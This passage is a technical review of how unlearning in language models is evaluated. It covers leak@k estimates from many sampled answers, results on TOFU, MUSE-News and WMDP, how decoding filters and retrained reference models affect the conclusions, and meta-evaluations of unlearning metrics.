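Σ (s(j) − s(j−1)) · (1 − C(j−1, k)/C(n, k)),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to n, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The formula gives the average of the highest score over every possible choice of k answers from the n.

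Suppose five answers score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and k is 2. There are ten possible pairs of answers.

| Highest score in the pair | Number of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5.0 |

The estimate of leak@2 is 5.0/10 = 0.50. For k = 1, the estimate is the average score, 0.28, and for k = 5 it is the highest score, 0.9.

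A researcher could instead generate just two answers and take the higher score. This estimate would also be correct on average, but it would vary more because it would depend on which two answers came up. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and calculated leak@k for values of k from 1 to 128.

The estimate for a single question is still coarse when k is close to n. With 200 answers and k = 128, it is 0 if no answer leaks, 0.64 if one does and 0.87 if two do. Averaging over hundreds of questions smooths this out. When the researchers repeated the whole measurement 25 times on one model, the standard deviation was 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128.

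### Results on three benchmarks

The TOFU test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 400 questions about 20 authors. A separate model scored each answer 1 if it implied the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results at T = 1 without truncation (top-p 1). The last column is the average score on facts the model was supposed to keep.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Kept facts |
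|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
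| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

GradDiff lowers the probability of the forget answers while continuing to train on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises the model in proportion to how probable the forget answers remain compared with the starting model. BLUR-NPO treats forgetting and retaining as two nested optimisation problems. NPO+ENT adds Scholten and colleagues' penalty on varied answers, but here it leaked more than plain NPO at every k.

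For NPO, the average leak rate over single answers is nearly the same with greedy decoding (19.0%) and sampling (20.5%), because two opposite changes nearly cancel out. When the greedy answer was safe (81% of questions), 10.7% of sampled answers leaked, and when it leaked (the other 19%), only 62.4% did. With more samples, many of the apparently safe questions leak at least once, and the score rises to 0.745.

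Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, searches for such leaks during training. In each of three rounds, it samples 20 answers to each forget question, adds the ones that reveal the fact to the forget set, and trains again. The near-zero result is impressive, but RULE trains on the same 400 questions and selects leaks with the same scorer that the test uses. A separate set of indirect questions, like those of Kim and colleagues, would show whether the facts are equally hard to obtain when the model is not asked for them directly.

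The researchers also summarise each curve with a growth rate γ, fitted to

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) · k^(−γ).

A smaller γ means leakage grows more slowly with the number of answers. The fit can be poor. For LoUK, with γ = 0.141, the formula predicts 0.52 at k = 128, but the measured value is 0.602. LoUK looks much safer than BLUR-NPO with a few answers but slightly less safe with 128, so the full curve is more useful than any single number.

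MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC articles, scored by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the short recorded answer that the model reproduces. At T = 1 without truncation, NPO's score rose from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128, and BLUR-NPO's from 0.12 to 0.79. RULE reached 0.68, well above its TOFU result. Its average score on questions about kept articles was 0.20, down from 0.32 before unlearning.

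The third benchmark, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and the researchers used the biology part. After RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text, leakage again rose with k. Chance alone could produce such a rise, because a model that picks one of the four options at random will choose the right one at least once in eight samples 90% of the time. No retrained model exists for WMDP, so the result should at least be compared with random choice. The researchers also had the model answer without options and used a language model to judge whether the text revealed the right answer. The RMU model leaked in this test too when sampling was unrestricted, which is better evidence of remaining knowledge, although there is still no retrained model for comparison.

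### What a strict filter hides

At top-p 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as k grew, even at a temperature of 1. This setting keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 0.2. If that happens at every position, all 200 answers are identical to the greedy one, so drawing more answers does not increase the measured leakage.

In the running example, top-p at 0.2 would exclude the target word, although the word has a 99.5% chance of appearing in 128 unfiltered samples. Top-p filtering doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so a flat curve at top-p 0.2 is not evidence of unlearning.

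A low temperature doesn't hide a close competitor in the same way. Suppose a model gives a wrong name a probability of 0.4 and the right name 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.2, the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong one's becomes (0.3/0.4)⁵, or about 0.24. If no other name matters, the right one still appears in 19% of samples, unless top-p removes it. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a case like this with NPO at T = 0.2. They asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv and looked at the most revealing of 128 answers. That answer gave the wrong name, Amos Golan, with top-p at 0.2 and the right one, Moshe Ben-David, with top-p at 1.

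A strict filter is a real safeguard if a company keeps its model on its own servers and users can't change the filter. It offers no protection once people can download the weights. To test the unlearning method rather than the decoder, a researcher should measure leakage without truncation and separately report the result under the deployed settings.

### What a model can guess

The retrained model in the TOFU table has never seen the forgotten authors, yet its score rises from 0.169 to 0.622 at k = 128. A nonzero score therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers anything. NPO's score at k = 128 is 0.745, which is only 0.123 above the retrained model's but would look like near-total failure if compared with zero.

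Some TOFU answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess. If every question were equally easy, with a 16.9% chance that each answer is correct, eight answers would include a correct one 77% of the time. The measured rate at k = 8 is only 38.0%, so the model must guess some answers often and others almost never. The pattern also appears on MUSE-News, where one question asks for the new number of a Polish bus route previously numbered 666. The most revealing of the retrained model's 64 answers gave the right number, 669.

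Errors by the automatic scorer can also add up over many samples. If it wrongly accepted 0.5% of answers at random, a model that never revealed anything would score 0.47 at k = 128. The scorer also seems to miss correct answers, since the model trained on the facts scored only 0.288 at k = 1. Comparing against the retrained model cancels part of this error because the same scorer grades both models, but not all of it if the two models phrase their answers differently.

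One way to use the reference is to calculate how much of the original excess remains:

remaining share = (unlearned − retrained)/(before unlearning − retrained).

For NPO, the share of excess leakage that remains is 0.037/0.119, or 31%, at k = 1 and 0.123/0.264, or 47%, at k = 128. By this calculation, NPO removed about two thirds of the excess leakage in single answers but only about half in 128 answers. GradDiff left about 80% in both cases.

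BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every k, so its remaining share is negative. It must have suppressed some answers that a model without the knowledge would have guessed, unless the difference is specific to this retrained model. The 25 repeated measurements capture only sampling noise, not how much the retrained model's score would change with a different random seed for retraining.

### Zero or equality with the retrained model

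Privacy is a good reason to aim for equality between the unlearned model and one retrained without the deleted data. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU around the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a company to remove their data. The retrained model shows what would have happened without those data. If it guesses someone's profession correctly, the guess can't have come from the deleted record. Requiring the unlearned model to reveal less than the retrained one would mean protecting the person against inferences that any similar model could make.

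Scoring below the retrained model can harm privacy. Suppose a retrained model guesses ten occupations for someone's father, each 10% of the time, and one of them is right. An unlearned model never gives the right one and divides its answers among the other nine. An occupation with a 10% chance of being guessed has only about a 0.00003 chance of never appearing in 100 answers, so someone who knows the usual guesses can identify the true occupation by its absence. Cho and colleagues describe a related problem in image generators. When asked for a picture in Van Gogh's style, some unlearned models produced images with no recognisable style, while retrained models consistently used a wrong one. The lack of a recognisable style therefore shows that Van Gogh was removed from the model.

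Matching a retrained model is the wrong goal when the content itself is dangerous. A retrained model might work out a hazardous procedure from ordinary textbooks, and the harm would be the same as if it had memorised it. Kim and colleagues' bound suits this case because it limits every revealing answer, whatever its source. Its drawback is that it also limits answers that are easy to guess. To keep "leadership" out of every answer about an author's subject, a developer would have to suppress an ordinary word where it is a reasonable guess.

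A copyright holder's interest may differ again. A passage of 50 tokens is almost impossible to guess, so the retrained model would usually have a close to zero probability of reproducing it, and the two goals nearly coincide. They differ most for short answers and common words, where a single appearance is also the weakest evidence of memory.

Cho and colleagues test for equality more directly than forget quality does. Their measure, FADE, samples answers from both models and compares the probabilities that the two models give them:

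FADE = E_retrained[ln(P_r(x)/P_u(x))] + E_unlearned[ln(P_u(x)/P_r(x))].

Here P_r and P_u are the probabilities of answer x under the retrained and the unlearned model, and the subscript of each E shows which model the answers are sampled from. Identical models score 0. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question without truncation. They also compared models retrained with different seeds to measure the score that training randomness alone produces. None of the five unlearning methods they tested on TOFU scored that low, and two of them moved further from the retrained model as unlearning continued.

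Retrained models can disagree considerably with one another. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, three of them gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. Their probabilities for "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" were closer, at 15%, 41% and 18%. Cho and colleagues emphasise that all three favour the same group of plausible guesses, and every unlearned model gave those guesses a probability below one in a million. But one retrained model is an unreliable reference for a test of a single word, because another could give that word a probability many times higher or lower.

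A high FADE score doesn't prove a leak either, because gibberish, refusals and unusual phrasing all increase the distance from the retrained model. One of the unlearned models still gave the true answer, civil engineer, among its most likely responses, while three others repeated single words. Both behaviors raise the FADE score, so a researcher also needs a leakage measure to tell them apart.

### Suppression that goes too far

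On the WMDP multiple-choice questions, NPO scored 26% for every k and every decoding setting, about what random guessing gives in a single attempt. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", NPO chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. When NPO had to answer freely, it produced gibberish. Asked about contaminated peanuts, it wrote a string of placeholder symbols and then an instruction to review a kitchen appliance. Its leakage score in this test was 0, the best possible result, because leakage scores don't measure whether an answer makes sense.

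The same kind of damage can also raise a model's forget quality score. In the Llama 2 experiments in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, one combination of methods scored 0.016 when forgetting 1% of TOFU, while the others scored between about 0.0001 and 0.0003. But that combination reduced the model's general usefulness from about 0.63 to zero. A broken model may assign similar probabilities to right and wrong answers, which makes its truth ratios resemble those of a model that never learned the facts.

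TOFU therefore reports the model's usefulness separately. Maini and colleagues measure answer probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio on questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. They then take the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which is close to zero if any one score is. In one of their experiments, the damage was greatest for the retained authors, smaller for real authors and almost absent for general facts, so a test that used only general facts would have missed most of it.

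Damage can also stay hidden if every question comes in its own prompt. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, put one question to be forgotten and one to be retained into the same prompt, in both orders. Their score is

SEPS = max(R − F, 0),

where R is the average quality of the answers to the retained questions and F is the same average for the forgotten ones. A model that answers everything and a model that refuses everything both score 0, while a perfect score is 1. One method had a forgetting score of 0.97 and a usefulness score of 0.72 on separate questions, but a SEPS of only 0.04. Once a forbidden question appeared, the model also failed to answer the harmless one. For word suppression, the equivalent would be to measure how the probabilities of unrelated words change in texts where the forbidden word is a natural choice.

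### Testing the measures

Researchers can use TOFU to train models with and without the same facts, so they can also test the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve measures this way, using 30 models trained with the facts and 30 without. It presented the facts in different formats, such as biographies and paraphrases, so that a measure couldn't succeed just by detecting one wording.

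They call a measure faithful if it gives higher scores to models trained on the facts than to models that weren't. They quantify this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen one that wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. ROUGE reached 0.79, so it ranked the two models in the wrong order in about one comparison in five.

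A model can keep a fact in its weights without producing it, so a low output probability doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Dorna and colleagues therefore also test whether a measure's conclusion still holds after the model is changed. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, adds no knowledge, so it shouldn't make a forgotten fact reappear. Brief retraining on the forget set does add knowledge, but an unlearned model shouldn't regain the facts faster than a retrained model learns them. On a scale where 1 is best, ROUGE scored 0.93 for quantization and only 0.48 for retraining. Many models that looked unlearned by ROUGE relearned the facts suspiciously fast.

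*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the test to 20 measures and 150 unlearned models. The paper's own measure, which examines the model's internal activity, ranked first. This result is encouraging for internal tests, but an independent group should repeat the comparison. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same approach to models that process both images and text.

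The original twelve measures did not include leak@k, so it is unclear which number of answers, k, best separates models with the knowledge from those without it. In the TOFU table, the gap between the original and the retrained model grows from 0.119 at k = 1 to 0.283 at k = 32, then shrinks slightly to 0.264 at k = 128 as the retrained model's guesses accumulate. A moderate k may therefore measure memory best, although a larger k better represents a determined user. A researcher could test this by running leak@k on all 60 models from the OpenUnlearning comparison.
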